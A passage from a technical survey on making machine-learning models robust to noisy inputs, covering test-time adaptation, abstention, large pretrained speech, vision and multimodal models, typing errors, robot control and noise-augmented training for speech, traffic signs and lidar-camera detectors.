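$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. With two labels, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Confident predictions tend to be right more often, so Tent pushes the network towards confidence. For each batch of images, it does the following:

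1. Re-estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in every normalisation layer from the batch.
2. Predict the labels and output them.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions.
4. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers this entropy, and leave all other weights alone.
5. Use the new values for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. On ImageNet-C, re-estimating the statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, and Tent lowered it to 44.0%. The best single training method in that comparison, adversarial noise training, had an error of 50.2%.

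The objective is flawed because a network can reach zero entropy by giving every picture the same label with full confidence. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by changing few parameters and averaging over a whole batch, but the objective still allows it.

### Small batches, single classes and long use

The statistics of a batch depend on its contents as well as its noise. If every picture in the batch shows a dog, the new mean is the mean for dogs, and subtracting it removes much of what distinguishes dogs from other things. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Re-estimated statistics, combined with predictions from mirrored pictures, worked well when the classes were mixed. When the pictures arrived one class at a time, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for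 the unchanged network. PACS tests changes in artistic style rather than noise, but the same thing could happen to a camera watching a motorway, where almost every picture shows a car.

In *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024), methods that depend on normalisation statistics also collapsed when they received too few images per step. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) identifies batch normalisation as a crucial obstacle to stable adaptation when batches are small, corruptions are mixed or some classes dominate. Networks with normalisation that does not depend on the batch were more stable but still failed in many cases.

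When a network adapts by minimizing entropy over a long period, its errors build up, because making a wrong prediction more confident shifts the weights, and the shifted weights produce more wrong predictions. Early tests missed this because they restored the original network before each new corruption. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark in which one corruption fades into the next over 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches, without restoring the network between corruptions. They compared existing methods with a very simple one, also called RDumb, which minimizes entropy but returns to the original weights after every 1,000 batches.

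The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent. The second column covers the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at full severity, presented as one sequence, and the last two columns give results from the long benchmark.

| Method | ImageNet-C in sequence | Long, easy | Long, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
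| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 |

Tent and CoTTA both ended up far below the unadapted network, even though CoTTA restores a few random weights to their original values at every step as a safeguard. EATA, which skips uncertain and repetitive predictions and penalises weights that drift too far, was the only earlier weight-adjusting method that stayed above the unadapted ResNet-50. When Press and colleagues used a vision transformer, EATA fell below the unadapted model (38.5% against 42.0%), while RDumb reached 50.2%. Recomputing the statistics alone never caused a collapse, presumably because they start afresh with each batch and carry no errors forward.

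RDumb resets the model to its starting state at regular intervals and also uses EATA's rule for skipping predictions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset, and that the best interval probably differs from case to case. Once the model is in use, an engineer has no labels with which to find that interval.

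### Test-time adaptation in 2026

Tent still works on familiar tests. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that Tent raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 13.3 points and that using new statistics alone raised it by 12.2, so most of the benefit came from the simplest step. None of the methods collapsed over 256 batches, but that is a very short run compared with the 117,000 batches Press and colleagues used.

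*Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested adaptation on models that interpret recordings of brain activity. The gains were inconsistent, and adaptation often made the models worse. Methods that adjust weights by gradient steps, as Tent does, were more likely to do harm.

Adaptation also takes time, which delays each prediction or the start of the next. Sreeram and colleagues simulated deadlines, impatient users and limited computing budgets. If a camera keeps sending pictures and a slow method can process only half of them, the method has to be twice as accurate on those to match the network without adaptation. The method that most often did best without time limits lost in 211 of 240 tests with them. The best choice depended on the corruption and the time limit.

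Zhang and colleagues propose deciding batch by batch whether to adapt. Their controller, PORTAL, gets the correct labels for a few inputs and uses whichever version of the model does best on them. On the PACS pictures that arrived one class at a time, it reached 51.3%, about the same as no adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, where adaptation is reliable, it scored 79.3%, against 79.7% for adapting every time. PORTAL thus mainly protects against adaptation that makes the model worse, and somebody has to supply labels while the system is running.

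Test-time adaptation comes closest, of the methods covered so far, to handling noise that nobody specified in advance, because it learns about the noise from the noisy inputs themselves. But it needs a series of inputs that share the same noise and include a good mixture of classes, so it cannot do much for a single noisy photograph.

### Detecting bad inputs and handing them over

A system can also decline to answer, but it needs a sign that the input is degraded. Adaptation research offers two. Wang and colleagues found that the entropy of predictions rises with the severity of corruption. Schneider and colleagues found that they could predict the error rate from how far the statistics inside the network had moved from their training values. Their accuracy estimates were off by only one or two points when they fitted the relation on the same corruption, and by 5 to 15 points when they fitted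 it on a different corruption of the same family, such as another kind of blur. These estimates are accurate enough to trigger a warning, but they require a batch of images and can't be made for a single one.

Declining to answer lowers coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pictures are clear and 100 are foggy, and that a classifier is right on 95% of the clear ones and 50% of the foggy ones. It makes 95 errors. If a detector sends 80 of the foggy pictures and, by mistake, 45 of the clear ones to a person, coverage falls to 87.5% and the error rate on the remaining pictures falls from 9.5% to 6.0%. The classifier would have got about 83 of those 125 pictures right.

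The workload on the worst days is much higher than these averages. When fog covers the whole region, every picture is foggy and the detector sends 80% of them to a person, who has to check 800 pictures in a thousand instead of the usual 125. A clinic with dark examination rooms has the same problem all year round, as the Thai staff found when the model could not grade the retinal photographs they took. If the patient is still there, retaking the photograph in better light would be cheaper than a specialist's opinion.

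The detector also makes mistakes. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Parakeet, the noisy and enhanced versions of 1,099 recordings led to different error rates. In 240 of these recordings (22%), the recogniser was more confident about the version with the higher error rate. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) shows a dilemma in dictation. OpenAI's hosted Whisper wrote text for all ten clips that contained no speech, mostly "you" or a phrase thanking viewers for watching. A filter that discards silent audio prevents this, but it also discarded whispered speech.

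A handover also takes time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second, so a driver alerted just before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes, cannot react in time. The detector therefore has to respond to thickening fog long before the camera fails, which means more false alarms and lower coverage.

A second sensor responds faster than a person, but how much it helps depends on how often both sensors fail together. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and a radar misses 5%. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.5% of cases. If the radar misses only people whom the camera also misses, both miss 5%, which is no better than using the radar alone. Testing each sensor separately cannot distinguish these cases, so engineers have to run both in the same fog and count the pedestrians that both miss.

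## What large pretrained models add

Engineers cannot prepare training examples of noise they have not thought of, but training on web data partly solves this problem. People upload photographs taken in fog, recordings made in bars and messages full of typing errors, so a model trained on billions of such items is trained on many kinds of noise that no engineer selected. Very large and varied training data is therefore the most promising general technique so far.

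### Noise that is already in the data

The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes Whisper's robustness to the size and variety of its training data. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts that are sometimes wrong, covering many accents, speaking styles and background noises. This explanation fits the similarity account of transfer, because a broader collection is more likely to contain something similar to a new noise.

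The same breadth makes it hard to test whether the model generalises to new kinds of noise. Nobody has listed the kinds of noise in those 680,000 hours, so we can't be certain that any realistic noise is missing from them. A model that scores well in street noise may have generalised, or it may have trained on thousands of clips that contain street noise. The difference doesn't matter to a buyer who expects street noise, but it does matter for noise that rarely reaches the web, such as the stripes from one company's overheated sensor.

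It is also easy to explain a model's results after the fact by what its training data contained. Wang, Jia and colleagues found that CLIP did poorly on synthetic corruptions, and suspected that its training data lacked images corrupted in this way (*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2024). Li and colleagues, who built LAION-C, suggest instead that the data did include such images, and that this may explain why CLIP does so much better than ImageNet-trained models on older benchmarks. Neither group could check, because OpenAI has not released all of CLIP's training data.

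One experiment suggests that pretraining provides more than a memory of particular noisy pictures. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) trained networks called Proteus to imitate DINOv2, using only the 1.2 million pictures of ImageNet, whereas DINOv2 had learned from 142 million. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, the smallest Proteus scored 50.5 and the DINOv2 model of the same size scored 54.3. For the largest pair, the scores were 29.9 and 31.4. A network can apparently acquire this robustness by imitating a pretrained model, without training on the web pictures itself, although the pretrained model still needed them.

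### Speech recognisers since Whisper

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, compared it with 14 recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The researchers added white noise or pub chatter to LibriSpeech recordings. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the noise is barely audible, many of the other models did better than Whisper, as expected given that they had trained on this kind of speech. Their error rates rose faster as the noise grew, and Whisper outperformed all of them in pub noise at ratios below 10 dB.

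The same paper provides good evidence that Whisper is more robust than its accuracy on clean speech would predict. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On 13 other sets of recordings, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. On CHiME-6, a collection of conversations in noisy homes, wav2vec 2.0 had a rate of 65.8% and Whisper 25.5%. But these sets also differ from LibriSpeech in accent, vocabulary and style, so noise accounts for only part of the gap.

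Newer speech recognisers do well in moderate noise. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents recognisers for more than 1,600 languages and uses another model to estimate the noise in each development recording. On the noisiest 1% to 5%, its seven-billion-parameter recogniser with a language model got at most 10% of characters wrong in every group of languages. But these were the noisiest of a fairly ordinary set of recordings, so the test included little extreme noise.

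*Mega-ASR* (2026) notes that most tests cover only one or two problems at a time, while a real recording may combine noise, echo, a distant microphone and dropped data. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) partly addresses this gap with separate tests for music, for noise such as traffic or crowds, and for conversations in which people talk over each other. Overlapping speech remains a clear weakness. In the tests by Zolkepli and by de Oliveira and colleagues, Parakeet made far more errors with a second voice than with loud added noise.

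Scale also helps less in languages with little training data. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper models on Javanese and Sundanese, then tested them with eight classes of background sound that were not in the training data. Whisper had already learned from a vast amount of web audio, but in one comparison, fine-tuning on speech with added noise rather than clean speech still cut the word error rate of Large-v3, the largest model, from 79.9% to 41.4%.

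### Early image-text models

The first results on images were mixed. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022) tested how well models match pictures to captions. Every model got worse when the researchers corrupted the pictures, and zoom blur hurt most models more than any other corruption. CLIP was the most robust, which the paper tentatively attributes to CLIP's training on 400 million pictures.

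Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with networks of similar design trained on ImageNet. CLIP did better on natural photographs from other sources than its clean accuracy predicted. On synthetic corruptions and deliberate attacks together, it scored 11.8% lower on average than the ImageNet networks. The comparison put CLIP at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. A CLIP ResNet-50 classified 59.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. After allowing for clean accuracy, Wang and colleagues found the two about equally robust to the synthetic changes, so in this case training on web data had not made CLIP more robust to them.

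*DINOv2* (2023) gives another reason to doubt that the quantity of training data alone is enough. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, OpenCLIP scored 45.3 after training on two billion captioned pictures. iBOT, a smaller network trained on the far smaller ImageNet-22k, scored 43.9.

### Multimodal models given corrupted images

Current multimodal models answer written questions about pictures, and a question can often be answered, or at least guessed, from its text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore ran each test without the picture as well. They define the visual gain as the accuracy with a clean picture minus the accuracy with no picture, and divide the loss under a corruption by this gain:

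$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}\times100\%$$

At 100%, corruption cancels all the accuracy that the pictures added. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, answered 31.5% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge, and 24.4% without the pictures. The most damaging corruption lowered its score by 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7.1 points the pictures had added.

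The study covers 11 open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and 49 kinds of image change, most at three strengths. On MMBench, a test that depends more on the pictures, most mild corruptions lowered each model's score by at most one point. A few changes did far more damage. Mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the strongest darkening. The worst, a resampling operation called "upsample", lowered them by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such changes disrupt the small square patches these models divide a picture into, while darkening or compression leaves the patches' layout intact.

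Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, but doing so is not always noise, since it changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on top. The MMMU-Pro results are also uncertain. With only 532 questions in that test, chance alone can shift an accuracy near 40% by about four points.

Larger models in this study were only slightly more robust. On MMBench, the three sizes of Qwen3-VL lost an average of 3.9%, 5.2% and 3.5% of their visual gain, while those of InternVL3.5 lost 7.7%, 6.5% and 6.0%. The difference between the two families was larger than the difference between sizes.

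*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten hosted models, including some of the year's strongest, on geometry and physics questions about computer-drawn scenes, then repeated the questions with Gaussian noise added to the images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) added Gaussian noise to MMMU-Pro images for GLM-5.3. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) blurred the images that models used to operate appliances, and *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) blurred photographs of similar-looking birds, dogs and aircraft. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks at the strongest noise or blur setting in each study.

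| Study | Model | Task and noise | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jawaid and colleagues, October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Drawn scenes, grain | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | Drawn scenes, grain | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Drawn scenes, grain | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| *Fitting Vision Adapters*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | MMMU-Pro, Gaussian noise | 62.7 | 41.3 |
| *Household Devices*, September 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Operating appliances, blur | 55.0 | 38.5 |
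| | Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Vision-Pro | Operating appliances, blur | 16.3 | 10.2 |
| *Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, June 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL | Aircraft, true or false, blur | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| | InternVL3 | Aircraft, true or false, blur | 86.9 | 82.8 |

Grain is now a minor problem for these models, at least on large, simple shapes. None of the ten models lost more than about six points. But the test makes the weaker ones look more robust than they are. Based on the published scores, a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score about 37%. The weakest model scored 38.7% on clean pictures, so its score had little room to fall. By the same calculation, grain removed roughly a quarter of Claude Opus 5's lead over such a program.

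GLM-5.3 showed no clear loss up to $\sigma=0.1$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. It showed a large loss at $\sigma=1$, which turns most pixel values fully dark or fully bright.

Blur does more harm when the answer depends on a small detail, such as a button, icon or label on an appliance. Most of Gemini 3 Flash's 16.5-point drop on appliances had occurred by the middle of the three blur levels. Robustness also depends on the form of the question. On the true-or-false questions about aircraft, blur left Qwen2.5-VL not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while on multiple-choice questions about the same aircraft its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 80.8%. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) found that blur, rotation, low contrast and cropping lead to different types of error on chemistry and mathematics questions, and that high accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict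 robustness.

The best evidence on how chatbots handle distortions that were almost certainly rare in training is older and comes from LAION-C. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 54.1% of its images correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. People tested in the laboratory averaged 47.0%, and the best of them scored 55.2%.

Restoring a corrupted image's features inside a multimodal model seems to do little for accuracy. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) tried to make the internal features of corrupted images match those of the clean versions. Across five corruptions at three severities, the average change in accuracy, calculated from the published results, was practically zero. Adapting the interface that reads these features raised accuracy by about 0.7 points, whether or not the features had been restored.

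### Why one wrong letter matters

Most language models receive text as numbers that stand for tokens, rather than as individual letters. Tokens are common words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a program called a tokenizer divides the text into them. If the list contains "hospital", "hos", "pt" and "ial", the correctly spelled word is one token, but "hosptial", with two letters swapped, becomes "hos", "pt" and "ial". The model then receives three numbers, none of which it would normally associate with a hospital.

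Dropping the whole word would disturb the sequence less, because the other tokens stay the same and no misleading ones appear. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that models of very different designs lost performance at nearly the same rate when whole words were corrupted, but their results diverged when single characters were corrupted. The researchers attribute this divergence to the tokenizer.

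Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models on typing errors in 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, imitates slips on each language's keyboard:

1. Choose a word, with longer words more likely.
2. Choose a position in it, with the middle and end more likely.
3. Replace the letter with a neighbouring key, add a letter, delete one, or swap two letters that different hands type.
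4. Repeat until the text has the chosen number of errors, such as one for every ten words.

In most languages, people found MulTypo's errors more natural than random ones. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged so that an error cannot change the correct answer to a sum. This makes the test fair but leaves out typos in numbers, which can be serious. If a nurse types "50 mg" instead of "5 mg", a model may have no way to tell which dose was meant.

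With one error per ten words, the Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters lost 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7% of their average score. Size helped less in the Qwen family, where the losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Errors had little effect on judging whether one sentence follows from another and a much larger effect on mathematics problems. English was among the most robust languages. Qwen lost 5.6% of its score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Gemma lost 11.9% in Russian, so plenty of training text in a language may not be enough to make a model robust to errors in it.

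The type of error matters as much as the number of errors. Zhao and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model school mathematics problems containing errors in four languages. The errors came from MulTypo or real Wikipedia corrections, or were random. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Errors per 100 words | MulTypo | Wikipedia | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
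| 40 | 42.7 | 36.2 | 26.0 |
| 70 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

The model is most robust to errors that imitate keyboard slips. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its training text already contained many of these, which would be the same mechanism as for Whisper. The Wikipedia errors reduce performance much more at high rates, perhaps because some of them replace a word with one of a different meaning. The study tests only models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is only weak evidence about the much larger hosted models.

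### Remedies for typing errors

Two simple remedies did not make models more robust to typing and spelling errors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models lost as much to typing errors as the untuned ones, and sometimes more. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between scores on clean and misspelled questions.

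Longer reasoning might give a model more chances to notice a nonsensical word. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen models on competition mathematics, which requires long chains of reasoning, and accuracy still fell for nearly every model and language as errors increased. They did not compare long and short reasoning on the same problems, so longer reasoning may have reduced the loss without removing it. Asking the model to correct the question first would make it a spelling corrector, with the same risk of miscorrecting rare names.

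The evidence for training on noisy text is stronger. Tao and colleagues report that it can make a model robust to errors in characters or in whole words, depending on which the engineer targets.

Another approach gives the model bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of tokens. In "hosptial", six of the eight bytes match the correct word in the same positions, so the misspelling changes the input much less than it would with tokens. However, a text has several times as many bytes as tokens, which makes processing slower. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reduces this slowdown by grouping bytes into patches.

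Its developers tested it on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with character noise added to the text. It scored an average of 8 points higher than a token-based model trained on the same data. It also beat Meta's Llama 3.1, a token-based model trained on far more text, so the extra data had not made up for the weakness of tokens.

*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found a similar gap. Its byte model scored 39.7% on text in capitals, compared with 29.6% for a Llama 3.2 model of similar size. Byte models also did better on clean text in this study, so not all of the difference is due to robustness. Typing errors are only one reason to prefer bytes. *TokSuite* (2025), which tests how the choice of tokenizer affects a model, also includes missing spaces and scanning errors, such as a zero in place of the letter O.

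### Robots with noisy cameras

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Such models usually build on a pretrained multimodal model, but they are much more fragile than the chatbots. *StableVLA* (2026) reports how often a simulated robot arm completed its tasks when its camera images contained corruptions from ImageNet-C. The table gives the success rate in per cent for four groups of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. "Long" tasks have several steps.

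| Corruption and severity | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 71.4 | 96.6 | 90.6 | 59.2 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 9.4 | 83.0 | 41.8 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 | 38.6 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 60.2 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 46.2 | 0.4 |
| Fog, 5 | 25.6 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 17.8 |

At severity 3, noise hardly affects three of the four groups but lowers results on the long tasks by 34 points. Errors add up over a long task. If a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row and each is right 99% of the time, the robot succeeds in 82% of attempts. If noise lowers the 99% to 97%, it succeeds in only 54%. A drop too small to notice in a question-answering test can sharply lower a robot's success rate.

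On a second benchmark, CALVIN, the score stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 under noise, blur and fog, compared with 0.46 on clean images. This is probably because something other than image quality limits the score, rather than because the robot is robust.

Trials with physical robots support the same conclusion. In *RobustVLA* (2025), noise, dead pixels, motion blur and changes in lighting often caused existing models to misjudge the edges of objects or how far a task had progressed. The paper's method trains the model to choose the same action for clean and disturbed inputs.

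*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) uses a network to repair the image before it reaches the robot's model, and reports success rates close to those on clean images even under severe corruption. Cleaning the input seems to help robots more than it helps large speech recognisers, possibly because robots learn their movements from a fairly small set of clean recordings, so what the pretrained model learned from noisy data may not carry over to the robot's actions.

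### Robustness compared with clean accuracy

In image models, robustness has clearly improved by more than the rise in clean accuracy would explain. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models* reports results for three sizes of DINOv2, all trained on the same images. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.3%, and the ImageNet-C score, where lower is better, fell from 54.3 to 31.4. The gap between clean and corrupted error shrank from about 36 points to 18 if these scores are plain error rates, or from about 24 to 11 if they are relative to AlexNet. The share of clean accuracy retained under corruption also rose, so the improvement is both absolute and relative.

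The choice of training images and the training method evidently matter as well as size. In *DINOv3*'s comparison, EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters, more than twice as many as DINOv3, and almost the same clean accuracy, but its ImageNet-C score is 33.0, far worse than DINOv3's 19.6. Web-DINO is about as large as DINOv3 and scores 31.2.

The evidence that robustness improves faster than accuracy is weaker for language models, since larger size reduced the relative loss clearly in Gemma but not in Qwen. In the hosted multimodal models, Jawaid and colleagues found no consistent link between accuracy on clean images and sensitivity to grain.

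Even with a very large pretrained model, engineers who know what noise to expect can gain a great deal by training on it. Li and colleagues tested a large vision transformer, trained on two billion web pictures and then on ImageNet, on the distorted pictures in LAION-C. It classified 57% of them correctly. After further training on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions, its accuracy rose to 88%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

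## Working recipes in speech recognition, driving and medicine

Engineers in speech recognition, driving and medicine routinely train models on the noise they expect. The steps are much the same in all three fields, but the noise recordings, physics and serious errors differ, so engineers can reuse little beyond the steps.

### Speech: adding noise and echo to clean recordings

In multi-condition training, engineers add noise and room echo to clean speech and train the recogniser on the result, with the original transcript as the correct answer. They need clean speech, recordings of noise alone, and room impulse responses. An impulse response describes what a microphone in a particular room picks up after a single sharp click: first the direct sound, then the reflections from the walls. If $s$ is the clean speech, $h$ the impulse response and $n$ the noise, the training example is

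$$y(t)=\sum_k h(k)\,s(t-k)+g\,n(t)$$

The sum adds a delayed copy of the speech for every reflection. The factor $g$, from the section on measurement, scales the noise to the chosen SNR. If the speech has a power of 0.04 and the noise recording has a power of 0.01, the engineer multiplies the noise by 0.36 for an SNR of 15 dB, by 1.12 for 5 dB, and by 3.56 for −5 dB.

The research laboratory of Mitsubishi Electric, MERL, used a current version of this recipe to train a system that extracts one speaker's voice from a mixture. According to *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026), the engineers prepared the audio as follows:

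1. With probability 0.8, add the echoes of a randomly chosen room. A fifth of the impulse responses come from simulation, which includes very large rooms to cover extreme echoes.
2. With probability 0.8, pick a noise from one of eight collections, with extra weight on fairly steady noises such as wind.
3. Draw an SNR at random between −5 and 15 dB, scale the noise and add it.

If the draws for echo and noise are independent, 64% of the examples get both and 4% stay clean.

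The idea dates from 1987, when Richard Lippmann and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory trained a recogniser on words spoken in several styles, such as fast, soft and loud, and called this multi-style training. Around 2000, the Aurora-2 benchmark offered two standard training sets, one clean and one with added noise. *An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) reports that recognisers trained on the noisy set got about 80% right at 5 dB. *Interpreting DNN output layer activations* (2018) describes Aurora-2's successor, Aurora-4, which has about 15 hours of training speech and six types of noise, including car and airport noise.

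The CHiME challenges brought the tests closer to real use. For the second one, the organisers recorded noise and echoes in a home. *An improved uncertainty propagation method for robust i-vector based speaker recognition* (2019) lists voices, a television, a game console, cutlery and footsteps among the sounds. For later challenges, including CHiME-4 and CHiME-6, the organisers recorded people speaking in noisy places, so the speech and noise did not have to be mixed afterwards.

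Multi-condition training works well on difficult recordings. *pMCT* (2022) took recognisers trained on 100 hours of speech and tested them on VOiCES, a collection of speech played back in real rooms, partly with music, television or babble (many people talking at once). Multi-condition training lowered the word error rate from 75.1% to 36.8%. On clean speech, the rate hardly changed, from 9.6% to 9.2%. The comparison favoured the ordinary recogniser, whose training included SpecAugment, a method that hides random parts of each recording. Babble tended to be the hardest noise because it resembles the speech being transcribed.

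Training on a variety of noises also seems to do little harm to performance on any one type. *DNN-based mask estimation for distributed speech enhancement in spatially unconstrained microphone arrays* (2020) compared networks that clean up speech. Networks trained on one type of noise, either artificial or recorded, did better on that type than on the other. A network trained on an equal mix of the two did as well on each type as the network trained only on that type.

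There is less evidence on new kinds of noise, partly because the noise held out for testing often resembles the training noise. *Self-supervised Pretraining for Robust Personalized Voice Activity Detection in Adverse Conditions* (2023), which still uses the name "multistyle training", holds out café noise for testing. But café noise contains a lot of babble, which was also in the training data, so it is not entirely new to the system. *Mask scalar prediction for improving robust automatic speech recognition* (2022) describes a stricter test of a system trained on 50,800 hours of speech. The test uses a microphone array that was not used in training and pink noise, a steady hiss that is strongest at low frequencies and unlike the training noises.

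*Auditory System for a Mobile Robot* (2016) objects that multi-condition training prepares a recogniser for particular conditions, so it works while the noise is steady but may fail on a robot that moves from one noise to another. MERL's method of drawing a new noise, room and SNR for every example partly answers this objection, because the recogniser never trains on one fixed condition.

### Driving: testing a traffic-sign reader

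Traffic signs are harder than speech because engineers cannot simulate dirt, shade and stickers by adding one recording to another. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and partners, examines the problem in two networks that recognise German signs. One network classified 99.0% of the 12,630 test pictures correctly and the other 97.4%. Both had trained on pictures with random crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees and small changes of colour.

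Their robustness score is stricter than average accuracy under noise. A picture counts as robust to rotation only if the network labels it correctly at every angle tested. The score leaves out pictures that the network mislabels even when they are unaltered.

Both networks scored at least 93.9% when tested with Gaussian noise, rotation, hue changes, and brightening or darkening of the whole picture. They did much worse in tests closer to real street conditions. Brightening some parts of the picture and darkening others, as sun and shade do, made both networks far more fragile, and they scored very low when the sign had a single sticker on it.

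Berghoff and colleagues also combined the changes in pairs. The network scored 94.7% when the sign was shifted, 93.0% when it was rescaled and 85.5% when it was both shifted and rescaled. It therefore failed on 5.3% of pictures with shifts alone and on 7.0% with rescaling alone. Even if no picture was in both groups, these failures add up to only 12.3% of pictures, while 14.5% failed the joint test. At least 2% of the pictures passed both separate tests and failed only under the combination, so testing one change at a time would miss them.

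Berghoff and colleagues recommend improving such a model in rounds. In each round, engineers test it, look for causes that the failures share, such as direct sunlight or very low light, add matching pictures to the training data and extend the tests. Berghoff and colleagues report scores only for the original networks, so their study is good evidence on how to find weaknesses but does not measure how well retraining removes them.

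### Cameras and lidar in simulated bad weather

A self-driving car also has to locate vehicles and people in three dimensions. Many experimental systems combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested such detectors with failed sensors and with simulated weather at five severities, and developed a remedy called Grace-BEV.

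The table shows mean average precision across object types. The detectors are DETR3D (cameras only), CenterPoint (lidar only) and BEVFusion-MIT (both), which is shown with and without Grace-BEV. If a detector does not use the failed sensor, its score is the same as on clean input.

| Condition and severity | Cameras | Lidar | Both | Both, Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
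| Fog, 5 | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Rain, 5 | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| Sun glare, 5 | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| Night, 5 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Snow, 4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| No lidar | 34.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 0.0 | 56.3 | 56.2 | 63.6 |

On clean data, combining cameras and lidar beats lidar alone by more than ten points. The standard combined detector leads by less than one point in the heaviest rain and falls behind in heavy snow. Without lidar, it detects nothing, even though its cameras still work. The detectors differ in design as well as in sensors, so a gap of a point or two means little, but the fall to zero is clear. The standard detector has learned to rely so heavily on lidar that it cannot use camera images alone.

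Grace-BEV gives the detector a second way to process camera images that does not depend on lidar. A small network looks at the lidar data and decides how much weight each of the two ways gets. Training proceeds in three phases:

1. Train the new camera path alone, starting from an existing camera-only detector.
2. Freeze both image paths and the lidar network, and train the parts that combine them. Remove the lidar data from a quarter of the examples and the camera images from another quarter.
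3. Train everything together at a low learning rate, with the same removals.

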